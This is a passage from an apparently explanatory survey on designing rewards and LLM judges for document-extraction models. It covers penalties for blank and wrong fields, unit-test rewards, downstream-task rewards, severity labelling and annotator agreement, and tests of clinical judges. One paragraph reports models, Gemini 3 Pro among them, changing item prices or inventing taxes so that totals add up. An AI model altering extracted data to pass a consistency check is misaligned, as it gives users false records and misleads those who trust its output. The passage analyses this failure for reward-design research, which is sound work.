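The record's reward is the average of its fields' rewards. A correct blank earns only 0.3 because a higher figure might teach the policy to leave everything blank. A small prompted language model decides whether fields such as the seller's name mean the same as the gold answer, so the reward still depends partly on a judge.

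The four numbers determine when guessing earns more than leaving a field blank. Suppose a number on a receipt is the invoice number with probability $p$, and that otherwise the receipt has no invoice number. Entering it earns $p - 0.5(1 - p)$ on average, and leaving the field blank earns $0.3(1 - p)$, so entering it is better if $p$ is above 0.44. If the receipt certainly has a total but the print is hard to read, a wrong total earns 0, the same as a blank. The policy should then always guess, even though an accountant would much rather have a blank than 12,500 where the receipt has 1,250.

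Lonkar gives a formula that could set such penalties according to cost. It says when a person should review a field instead of accepting the model's value. If an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and reviewed fields are still wrong with probability $r_H$, review is worthwhile when the model's probability $q$ of being right satisfies

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

With a review cost of 5 dollars and a residual error rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.975 for an error that costs 1,000 dollars and 0.73 for one that costs 20. A reward can reproduce these thresholds if leaving a field blank sends it to a reviewer. If a right value earns 1, a blank 0 and a wrong value $-b$, answering has a higher expected reward than leaving a blank only when the probability of being right is above $b/(1 + b)$. The penalty $b$ must then be 39 for the 1,000-dollar error and about 2.7 for the 20-dollar error. ReceiptBench's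 penalty for a wrong total is 0.

The ReceiptBench results show that even rough penalties change a model's behaviour. On 2,000 held-out images, an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.7736 after supervised tuning to 0.7950 after reinforcement learning, and its precision rose from 0.8319 to 0.8794. It wrongly supplied 142 invoice numbers, down from 398, and 128 invoice dates, down from 410.

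The 4-billion-parameter model gained less, from 0.7723 to 0.7788, and seems to have started leaving out too many values. If its overall scores follow the usual F1 formula, its recall fell from about 0.74 to 0.71. In an error analysis, it omitted 849 values and invented 248. F1 for the list of purchased items fell in both models, from 0.6462 to 0.6373 in the larger one. A third model, with 2 billion parameters, collapsed during training and ended at 0.4466, down from 0.6496. The ablation compares training stages rather than different penalties, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the penalties caused.

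Rules that link several fields could also be a simple way to catch serious errors. An invoice's total should equal its subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount, and a lost zero would usually make this check fail. Lonkar cautions that a failed check can also mean that the document itself is inconsistent. More seriously, Wang, Zhan and colleagues found that models, especially Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes changed an item's price or invented a tax so that the items would add up to the total. A reward for consistent sums would encourage this unless another check compares each number with the page.

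### Unit tests

In software, a unit test is a small program that checks one property of another program's output and returns pass or fail. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, used such tests to train olmOCR 2, a model that converts page images into text. Their tests check six things:

- a given phrase appears in the output;
- a given phrase, such as a page number, does not appear;
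- two passages come in the right order;
- a table cell has the right neighbours;
- a formula looks right when rendered;
- the output has no long repetitions or characters from the wrong language.

The paper gives two examples of why unit tests can be better than edit distance. In one, a passage runs across two blocks of text on a page that also has a figure caption. The caption may come before or after the passage but must not interrupt it. Edit distance penalises an output that puts the caption after the passage, because the reference happens to put it before. It also gives partial credit to an output that puts the caption in the middle or swaps the two blocks. The unit test checks only that the second block follows the first without the caption in between, so it accepts both correct orders and rejects both errors.

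The other example is a formula written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which different code can produce the same formula. One model's code differs a lot from the reference but renders correctly. Another model's code is closer to the reference but renders incorrectly, so edit distance ranks the wrong formula higher. The test instead renders the model's code and the reference, then compares the positions of their symbols.

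The same idea solves the problem with "Smith, John P.". A test could remove punctuation, ignore word order and require "John", "P" and "Smith". It would accept "Smith, John P." and "John P Smith" but reject "John Smith". Lonkar's framework similarly converts both values to a standard form before requiring them to be equal. With a weight of 20, such a test would deduct 0.69 from the reward for the lost initial and nothing for the reordering.

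Poznanski and colleagues needed many tests, and writing them by hand had taken hours for their earlier benchmark. Instead, they had a general model, Claude Sonnet 4, write a web page resembling a real document page. A program turned its code into tests, and the rendered page became the training image. The tests were correct even if Claude misread the original, because they described the page Claude had written. This produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, at a cost of about 12 cents a page.

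The reward was mainly the share of tests passed, so a page that passed four of six earned 0.67. Smaller rewards covered the output format. The final system averages the weights of six models trained with different random seeds. It scored 82.4 on the team's benchmark, compared with 78.3 for a model with only the supervised training. The score for tables rose from 77.9 to 84.9. These gains come from the new synthetic pages, reinforcement learning and model averaging together. The benchmark also uses the same kinds of test as the reward.

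The unit tests may not have been essential. *Infinity Parser*, which trains with a reward based partly on edit distance, reports 82.5 on the same benchmark. The two systems differ in many ways, though, and Poznanski and colleagues leave a controlled comparison for future work. Their examples show that edit distance can rank two outputs wrongly, but not how often this affects training.

For extraction, the main limitation is that somebody has to think of each test. The name test would reject "John Paul Smith", even if another page of the contract spells out the middle name. No simple program can tell that "funds for day-to-day operations" is a fair paraphrase of "working capital" but "funds for daily withdrawals" is not. A pass rate also counts a missing page number as much as a wrong interest rate unless the designer adds weights. Programs can generate thousands of tests from a page's code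 because the code determines what is on the page, but the code doesn't determine which details a lender will later depend on.

### Rewarding the task that uses the record

A designer can give the extracted record to the system that will use it and reward the policy if that system succeeds, instead of listing the important details. Each detail then counts toward the reward exactly as much as it affects the outcome.

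*AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) did this for knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (The Goose Woman, directed by, Clarence Brown). The policy reads documents and writes the triples. A frozen retrieval program then looks up material for a question, and the reward depends on what it finds. If the graph has to supply the facts, the reward is 1 when a language model judges that the correct answer follows from the retrieved triples, and 0 otherwise. If the graph serves as an index to the original texts, the reward is the share of relevant passages retrieved.

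One of the paper's examples shows the appeal of this approach, because the trained model recorded the dates of death it needed without anyone having assigned them a weight. The question was which of two film directors died first. The untrained model's graph recorded that one of them died in Baden-Baden, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. The trained model recorded that he died on 24 February 1974, and also had the other director's date of death.

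On five sets of questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model's graphs improved the average F1 of the final answers by 1.35 to 2.97 points with every retrieval method tested. The largest gain, from 38.31 to 41.28, came with a method that follows paths through the graph. The F1 of the triples themselves, which another language model checked against the source text, was also higher than before training. Graphs that had to supply facts became more complete and graphs used as indexes became more precise, which fits the purposes of the two rewards.

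*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu et al., 2025) applies the idea to memory. Its model reads a long series of conversations and documents in pieces, and selects what to write into a store of facts, a list of dated events and a short summary. It is not given the questions that will follow. A frozen system then answers those questions using only the stored memory, and the share of correct answers becomes part of the reward. The other parts of the reward are for valid commands, short memories and entries that a larger language model rates as appropriate.

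Training raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.389 to 0.642. GPT-4.1-mini, a larger general model using the same memory system, scored 0.517. The trained model also worked on inputs of more than 400,000 tokens, although its training inputs had at most 30,000. On a separate benchmark it scored 0.592, compared with 0.502 for a system that only searched the original text.

### Noise, credit and cost

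The most obvious reward for these systems is the quality of the final answer. Tsang and colleagues also tried this, scoring each generated answer by its word overlap with the correct one. With some retrieval methods, training on this reward gave worse results than no training, and the average for one method fell from 37.96 to 35.71. A slight change in phrasing could change the score, so the reward was too noisy to identify the better graphs. Their successful rewards measure an earlier step, whether the necessary information was available.

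Another difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which action caused a good or bad result. On the evaluation texts, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote roughly 7 to 10 triples per document. For the index reward, the policy reads 15 documents per question, so more than a hundred triples may share one reward. A useless triple is then reinforced as much as the one that made the answer possible. A field-by-field reward is much more specific because an error in one field lowers only that field's score, although GRPO still applies the record's total score to the whole output.

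Mem-α has the same problem, since every step in a long series shares the final score for correct answers. A language model also checks individual entries, which gives more specific feedback, and removing this check lowered the average score from 0.642 to 0.543. Much of the improvement therefore depended on a judge, which weakens the case for using downstream success to replace one. Mem-α also rewards short memories, and increasing the weight of that reward from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the score on one classification task from 0.658 to 0.176, as the policy shrank its memory for that task from 6,500 tokens to 800.

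Training compute varies widely. Tsang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in three to nine hours on two H100 GPUs. Training Mem-α took three days on 32 H100s, or about 2,300 GPU-hours.

Both systems also avoid delayed feedback by training on questions with known answers. A lender learns the result of an error much later. Regions Bank had no reason to notice the shortened middle name in its filing until the debtor went bankrupt, and most borrowers never go bankrupt. A policy trained on real losses would have very few examples, all from records that an older version of the model had written.

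### Right answers from inadequate records

A downstream task can also succeed even when the record is bad. *AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with an agent that answers questions about long documents by opening pages and writing notes. After the agent answered, a separate frozen model received only the question and the notes. If the agent's answer was right but this model could not answer from the notes, the notes had failed to preserve the evidence.

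Before any training, this was true of 43 of the agent's 172 correct answers, or 25.0%. When the researchers gave the agent the right pages directly, the share rose to 77 of 181, or 42.5%. The agent could answer from the page itself, so it did not need good notes.

Rewarding correct answers made this slightly worse. In a version of the agent that had already been through supervised training, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 43.2%, but the share of correct answers with inadequate notes also rose, from 17.7% to 19.9%. Zhou and colleagues then used a reward that also depends on whether the reader can answer from the notes. The table shows both rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages for a group with one sample of each kind.

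| Agent's answer | Notes sufficient | Answer-only reward | Advantage | AWM reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | yes | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.62 |
| right | no | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.21 |
| wrong | yes | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.30 |
| wrong | no | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.12 |

The answer-only reward encourages the first two outcomes equally. The AWM reward encourages only the first in this group, though in a group with mostly wrong answers it would also encourage a right answer with poor notes. Training with it raised accuracy to 45.4% and lowered the share of inadequate notes to 17.2%. That is a modest gain over answer-only training, and the experiments used only one model size. The effect also varied by source. For questions about tables, the share of inadequate notes rose from 15.2% to 23.9%, which is discouraging for document extraction, although the benchmark has only 143 such questions.

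The same failure could occur in extraction if the system that uses the record can also see the document or can answer from its own knowledge. AutoGraph-R1's final answering prompt allows the model to use its own knowledge when the graph is insufficient, so a correct final answer does not prove that the graph contained the facts. Its training check is stricter and tests whether the answer follows from the triples alone. Zhou and colleagues point out that even this kind of check can miss errors, because notes can be sufficient to answer a question and still contain other claims that the document does not support.

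This gap is serious for a record with several uses. For the bank's filing, a developer could build an almost ideal reward by running the registry's standard search under the name on the driving licence and checking whether it finds the filing. This would detect the shortened middle name without a list of severe errors. But it would not detect a wrong repayment date, and it would reject a name that is adequate for posting a letter. Each further use would need its own simulation, and errors that matter only in a use nobody simulated would not lower the policy's reward.

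Tsang and colleagues saw a mild form of this dependence. When they put their trained model into the original version of one of the retrieval systems, average F1 rose only from 32.09 to 32.47, and F1 fell on two of the five question sets. They warn that a graph built for one retrieval method may not suit another.

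## Labelling extraction errors by how much they matter

A learned judge could cover uses that nobody has simulated, but only if people who understand those uses have graded examples for it. This grading is harder than marking values right or wrong, because the annotator has to find the error by checking the source document, know how someone will use the record, and predict how the error would affect that use.

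A program can first list every field that differs from the gold answer, but some of those values will be correct. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) had people recheck values extracted from receipts, and 21% of the values that automatic labels had marked wrong were correct. The annotator therefore needs to see the original page as well as the extracted and gold values, and must be able to answer "no error".

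Some projects already record the consequences of errors to a limited extent. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of facts extracted from hospital discharge summaries, has an error class called "Clinically Altered Meaning". It covers items that are close to the source text but differ in a way that would matter to a clinician. The missing initial is an equivalent error in a legal document. However, omissions are a separate class and aren't graded by severity, so a missing drug allergy counts the same as a missing normal test result.

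### One use or several

Suppose a lender uses the loan record from the earlier examples for three jobs. People who do each job might grade the errors as follows. The grades are invented, but clinicians have used the same scale for speech-recognition errors.

| Error | Registering the lender's claim | Sending payment reminders | Yearly lending statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John Smith" for "John P. Smith" | significant | none | none |
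| Repayment date 30 days late | none | significant | minimal |
| Principal of 25,000 for 250,000 | none | significant | significant |

A single label for each error would have to merge the columns. Taking the worst grade makes all three errors significant, and taking the average makes the lost initial look minor. A project with one fixed use avoids this problem and gets more consistent labels, but its judge may be wrong about any other use.

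The alternative is to store a separate grade for each use and give the judge a description of the use along with the record. Annotators need to find and confirm each error only once, so adding a second use takes less work than building a second dataset, although it may require a different expert.

### Grades, preferences and marked errors

Annotators can record their assessments in several ways.

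| Design | What the annotator records | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute grade | a grade for the whole record | shows how bad a record is | some annotators are stricter than others |
| Pairwise preference | the better of two records | a strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree | doesn't show how much better, or why |
| Marked errors | the place, type and severity of each error | shows which detail caused the low score | slow, and annotators overlook errors |

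Preferences are awkward when a pair has no clear winner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, found many extremely ambiguous pairs in its data and discarded those that an annotator could not decide. In extraction, discarding such pairs would remove useful examples. An annotator has no reason to prefer "John P. Smith" to "Smith, John P.", and the judge needs to learn that the two are equally good. A project that collects preferences should therefore keep ties and train on them.

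Marking errors is more practical in extraction than in free text because the schema already divides the output into fields. It also lets the lender choose the weights later. If the lender decides that wrong dates matter more than it first thought, it can recalculate every record's score from the same labels.

### Severity weights in translation

Translation researchers have the most experience with marking errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators read each segment, usually a sentence or two, in the context of its document and highlight up to five errors. They give each error a type, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, for example because the meaning has changed significantly. A minor error is noticeable but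 causes no loss of meaning. Translators can also add a neutral remark to record a preference.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

The segment's score is the sum of the weights, averaged over three raters, so lower is better.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings of translation systems against the ability to tell the systems apart. The weight does not mean that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. A lender who copied these weights would be treating five clumsy descriptions as equally bad as one wrong name.

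The general MQM standard also has a critical grade, with a recommended weight of 100, against 10 for major errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped this grade because what counts as critical often depends on the application, and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. An extraction project can define critical errors if it knows how the extracted data will be used. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reports that a 2021 translation competition defined them as changes in meaning with health, safety, legal or financial consequences.

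### Experts and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to ten sets of English-to-German translations, three of them by humans. They also had crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators rate the same material on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows how five of the ten ranked under each method. The official ratings came from a 2020 competition that used both researchers and translators as raters.

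| Translations | Official ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (free paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B (machine) | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Human P was a translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. Professionals recognised it as correct and put it above every machine translation, while the crowd seems to have preferred more literal wording. Crowd workers also barely distinguished between systems, with averages from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for professionals. For Chinese to English, where the official ratings did come from crowd workers, one human translation rose from ninth to second under MQM, and one machine system fell from second to ninth.

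A judge trained on crowd labels could therefore penalise harmless paraphrases too heavily, as the similarity reward does.

The two professional methods produced almost the same ranking of systems, so expertise seems to have mattered more than marking errors. They agreed much less on individual segments, which matter more for a reward, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

For a loan record, the relevant expert is someone who knows what the registry accepts. Less specialised annotators could compare the values with the page and pass only the confirmed errors to the expert for grading. Even experts differ in strictness. Freitag and colleagues' six Chinese-to-English raters had similar workloads, but their average scores ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. The raters were rotated so that every possible group of three rated some documents. Without such rotation, a judge could wrongly treat a strict rater's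 documents as bad translations.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement between annotators limits how much a judge can learn from their labels. The simple percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben each grade the same 100 errors.

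| | Ben: severe | Ben: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: severe** | 2 | 4 |
| **Ana: not severe** | 4 | 90 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 errors. Each calls 6% of the errors severe, so chance agreement is $0.06 \times 0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.94 = 0.887$, and kappa is $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887) = 0.29$. If they had agreed that 46 errors were severe and 46 were not, with the same eight disagreements, kappa would have been 0.84. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a similar case from eye examinations, in which 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.18 or 0.77 depending on how common the finding is.

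Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to a dominant label. For Ana and Ben it is 0.91, mostly because they agree on the common label. They agreed on only two of the ten errors that at least one of them called severe. A project that needs to catch severe errors should report that count along with either coefficient.

Annotators can judge right and wrong fairly reliably. Gurram's three annotators reached 0.83 on a version of kappa for more than two people. Judgements of severity in translation are much less reliable. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found that agreement between people using MQM was well below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the errors two people marked was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor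 ones. It was 0.10 for wrongly formatted dates and 0.04 for names, though both kinds of error were rare in the data. The annotators had to search long passages, which is harder than checking a list of fields, and Almaghout and colleagues note that the threshold may be unrealistic for this task.

Some of the disagreement comes from missed errors rather than different opinions. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed their own earlier annotations and added 30% to 41% more errors. Agreement between separate groups of raters also rose after such a review. Annotators should therefore review their own labels before anyone settles their disagreements.

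### Settling disagreements or keeping them

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for extracting 30 fields from papers that describe machine-learning datasets. At least three annotators rated each value as correct, partially correct or not correct. A majority vote settled 95% of the values in 102 papers, and senior team members decided nearly all the rest.

This procedure gives each value a single label, but it can hide a fault in the schema. For the publisher field, agreement was slightly worse than chance (AC1 of −0.09) because annotators disagreed on whether it meant the website hosting the dataset, the paper's venue or the dataset creators' institution. A vote settles the label but leaves the field ambiguous, so rewriting the field's description is the better remedy.

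Disagreement about severity may reflect real uncertainty, since two lawyers can differ on whether a court would accept a shortened name. If two of three annotators call an error severe, a project can train the judge to predict 0.67 rather than 1. But averages can mislead. Under the MQM weights, an error that one annotator calls major and two overlook averages 1.67, while one that all three call minor averages 1. If the project keeps the individual labels and the annotators' reasons, it can check whether the 1.67 came from two lapses of attention or from one excessively strict annotator.

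### When a model drafts the gold answer

To save time, Arda and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in every field and asked annotators to check and correct its drafts. They repeated the procedure on ten papers with drafts from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to test whether using a model's drafts favoured that model. The table shows several models' scores on those ten papers against each gold set.

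| Model | Gold drafted by Sonnet 4.5 | Gold drafted by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |

People had checked both sets of gold answers, which covered the same papers, yet each drafting model did far better against the set it had drafted. Part of this advantage may be harmless, because a field can have several acceptable values and an annotator will usually keep the one already filled in. The ranking of the other models hardly changed, so the benchmark is still usable for comparing models that did not draft the answers.

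The bias is more serious when the data is used to train a judge. Suppose the drafting model often drops middle initials and annotators let this pass. "John Smith" becomes the gold answer, and a record with "John P. Smith" looks wrong. The missing initial never appears on the list of errors, so no annotator grades it. The judge learns to reward the drafting model's mistakes, and reinforcement learning passes them on to the policy. If the policy started from the same model, training would reinforce the mistakes it already makes.

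People follow suggestions in other labelling tasks too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled the themes of recorded conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident. They often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels and raised the model's measured performance.

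Suggestions can still be useful to experts. Riley and colleagues found that professionals who started from automatically marked errors annotated better than those who started from nothing, judged by agreement with twice-reviewed human annotations. But when the researchers planted false errors among the marks, the professionals left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for classifying speakers, reduced this risk by showing annotators the model's answer only after they had made a first judgement.

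### Which errors the labels should cover

The labelled errors should resemble those the policy makes, which can differ greatly from human errors. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with a clinical research assistant at filling in a 185-field schema from 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. In this disease, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The assistant got 98.4% of the fields right, and the best model got 86.0%.

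The assistant's mistakes were rarely medical. In a typical one, it read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but did not split them across the three required fields. The best model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, compared with 80.0% of free-text fields and 77.3% of fields with a fixed set of options, where it had to interpret negation or match clinical terms. Severity labels for human data-entry errors would therefore give the judge few examples of the errors that the model makes most often, which also need the most clinical knowledge to grade.

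Li, Deslandes and colleagues then added the names of the seven most clinically critical fields to the model's prompt. Mean accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.8%, but the standard deviation between reports was above six percentage points with both prompts, and they ran no significance test. They concluded that emphasising importance does not reliably change the model's behaviour. A prompted judge might have the same limitation, since a list of critical fields does not help it interpret a negated finding.

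### Severe errors are rare

If 1% of a model's errors are severe, a random sample of 2,000 labelled errors will contain about 20 severe ones. Setting aside half for testing leaves about ten to train on, and reward models learn little from very small datasets. Ten is also too few for a precise test. If the judge caught eight of the ten held out for testing, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 49% and 94%. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a judge that labelled every error as not severe would be right 99% of the time. Finding 500 severe errors by random sampling would take about 50,000 labels.

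The 20 severe errors may also be less varied than they look. Gurram found that errors on receipts cluster within documents, which roughly halved the effective sample size. Several of the 20 could come from one unusual template.

Annotators may also miss some of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage screening in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Reading a contract is a different task, but an annotator who has seen 200 harmless errors in a row could easily miss a harmful one.

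One remedy is to oversample severe errors by looking where they are likely, such as in names and amounts, in fields where several models disagree, or in invoices whose totals don't add up. This gives the judge more examples of severe errors but also makes it overestimate how common they are. Suppose half the training examples are severe, and the judge gives a new error a 90% chance of being severe, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of errors in use are severe, correcting for the difference means dividing the odds by 99, which lowers the probability to about 8%. Eleven of every twelve errors with that score would therefore not be severe. Without the correction, the reward would heavily penalise harmless variation.

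Correcting the odds does not help with errors that the search never found. The sample mostly contains the kinds of error its designers already suspected, so it includes few of the unlisted ones that a judge is meant to catch.

Oversampling can also change how annotators label errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in visual search experiments, bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes cases of the opposite shift, where people applied a category more broadly when its members became rare, and notes that feedback affects the direction. An annotator might therefore grade the same error differently in an enriched batch than in a random one. Putting some identical errors in both batches would show whether this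 happens.

The other remedy is to plant errors in correct records by deleting an initial, swapping two digits or removing a "not". This takes little effort and gives the exact location of each error. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) uses both natural and synthetic data. In its largest natural training set, 8,937 of 155,511 translations (5.7%) have a critical error, while its synthetic set has 4,000 with errors and 4,000 without.

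Planting an error does not show how severe it is, because a deleted initial matters for some uses and not others. The mix of planted errors will probably also differ from the mix that models produce. When CroissantMiner's annotators found fault with a draft, they marked it incomplete in 43.0% of ratings, said the information belonged elsewhere in 19.5%, and reported invented content in only 9.7%. Swapped digits resemble none of these, and numbers were among the fields that the best model handled well in the ultrasound reports. A judge trained mainly on planted errors could become very good at spotting errors that the policy rarely makes.

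## Testing whether a judge can tell serious errors from harmless ones

The closest published test of a judge against human severity grades comes from clinical speech recognition, where a one-word mistake can hide a symptom.

### Transcription errors graded by clinicians

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) studied automatic transcripts of patients' speech from 21 follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations in general practice. They selected 298 utterances in which the transcript differed from what the patient had said. Two ophthalmologists compared the two versions, with the preceding conversation for context, and graded each error by whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition: 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact and 2 for a change with significant impact. Their grades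 matched in 79% of cases (a kappa of 0.54), and most disagreements were between 0 and 1. They then met and settled their differences.

Existing metrics separated the clinicians' grades poorly. The standard metric is word error rate, the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted divided by the number spoken. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, it scored harmless transcripts on average only 0.15 higher than those with significant errors. The gap was 0.22 for BERTScore and 0.51 for the best metric, a small model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. Even the best metric had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the clinicians' grades.

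Two of the utterances show the problem.

| Patient | Transcript | Clinicians' grade | Word error rate | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not throat, but I can…" | "not so but i can…" | significant | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| "been feeling fine actually" | "it's sitting fine actually" | none | 0.33 | 0.89 |

In the first transcript, the doctor had asked whether the patient's throat was closing up, which can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. All 28 metrics rated that transcript better. Ellis and colleagues chose these examples to make their point, but they show the same pattern as the lost initial and the harmless paraphrase in the loan record.

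Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a written prompt. They did not train its weights. Instead, an optimiser called GEPA ran the prompt on a few labelled examples at a time, collected written feedback on the mistakes, had the model propose better instructions, and kept the candidates that did best on separate examples. This used 218 utterances for improving the prompt and 30 for choosing between candidates, which left 50 for the test. The optimiser scored each answer with this cost matrix:

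| Clinicians' grade | Judge: none | Judge: minimal | Judge: significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| minimal | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| significant | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Ellis and colleagues intended the matrix to penalise missed critical errors heavily, but it penalises them only about 1.2 times as much as false alarms. Grading a significant error as "none" loses 2.7 points compared with the right answer, and grading a harmless error as "significant" loses 2.2. A lender who could lose a claim on a property would probably want a much larger ratio.

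On the 50 test cases, the judge did better than one clinician and slightly worse than the other.

| | Accuracy (95% interval) | Kappa (95% interval) | F1, none | F1, minimal | F1, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% (82–96) | 0.816 (0.649–0.933) | 95.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| Clinician A | 94% (88–100) | 0.891 (0.764–1.000) | 98.4% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| Clinician B | 80% (68–90) | 0.567 (0.336–0.767) | 88.6% | 28.6% | 69.6% |

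These scores fit only one set of counts, which can be worked out from the table. The test set had 31 harmless, 6 minimal and 13 significant errors. The judge found 11 of the 13 significant errors, as many as clinician A and three more than clinician B. It also called two of the other 37 errors significant. This is a good result, but with only 13 significant errors, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 96%.

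The comparison with people also needs care. The two clinicians wrote the final labels together, so clinician A's 94% partly reflects how often A's view prevailed in their discussion. The judge's kappa was 0.713 with A's individual grades and 0.497 with B's, while the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.505. Both clinicians were eye specialists, although more than half of the 298 utterances came from general practice.

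The result also depends on the model and prompt together. Over five runs with the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average kappa of 0.790, compared with 0.645 for the next best model, 0.459 for GPT-5 and 0.138 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. GEPA had tuned the prompt to Gemini, so the other models might do better with prompts tuned to them. A developer who validates a large judge and then switches to a cheaper one for training, where it must score every sample, needs to repeat the test.

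The final prompt is partly a list of rules, which class reversed negations, wrong doses and wrong body parts as significant errors. One instruction concerns a patient who links a suspected migraine to family history, which looks like a single training case turned into a rule. Fifty cases from the same recordings cannot show how well the judge would grade kinds of error that its prompt doesn't mention. No one trained a speech recogniser against the judge.

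### Significant errors in radiology reports

A much smaller model can also learn to list errors and grade them. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to compare a generated radiology report with a reference report. It counts the findings that match and six kinds of error:

- a false finding;
- a missing finding;
- a wrong location;
- a wrong severity;
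- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make;
- a missing comparison of that kind.

It also marks each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

GPT-4 produced the training labels by annotating 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. A fifth of the pairs contained reports written by a trained model. The researchers created the rest by matching reports at random or by similarity, deleting and shuffling sentences, or altering individual findings. They used radiologists' labels only for testing, so the judge learned about severity from GPT-4's labels alone.

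The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

and is 0 if nothing matches. A report with eight matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.8, however many insignificant errors it has. Applied to the ten-field loan record, this formula would deduct 0.1 for the lost initial, if the judge called it significant, and nothing for "Smith, John P." or the paraphrase. All significant errors have equal weight, so missing a collapsed lung costs as much as inventing a comparison with an earlier scan.

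Ostmeier and colleagues tested the model on 200 report pairs in which six radiologists had counted the errors. The GREEN score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the radiologists' total counts, barely higher than the 0.61 of RadCliQ, an earlier metric fitted to such counts. The model's own total count correlated much more strongly, at 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. But these totals include both significant and insignificant errors, so a high correlation does not show that the model can tell them apart.

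The separate counts of significant and insignificant errors are less encouraging. The radiologists found an average of 0.47 insignificant errors per pair, and GREEN's count differed from theirs by an average of 0.51, so a program that always answered zero would have been closer. For significant errors, GREEN's count differed from individual radiologists' counts by an average of 1.02, compared with 0.83 between radiologists. GREEN can evidently find errors, but there were too few insignificant ones to show whether it recognises them.

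Two radiologists also chose which of two reports they preferred. GREEN chose the same report in 62% of the cases where the radiologists agreed, but the interval runs from 49% to 75%, so it may have done no better than guessing. GPT-4 matched their preference in only 23% of cases when asked directly for a preference, but in 68% when the formula was applied to its list of errors. On this small sample, having the judge list the errors and a fixed rule compute the score worked better than asking the judge for a preference.

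### Judges on extracted data

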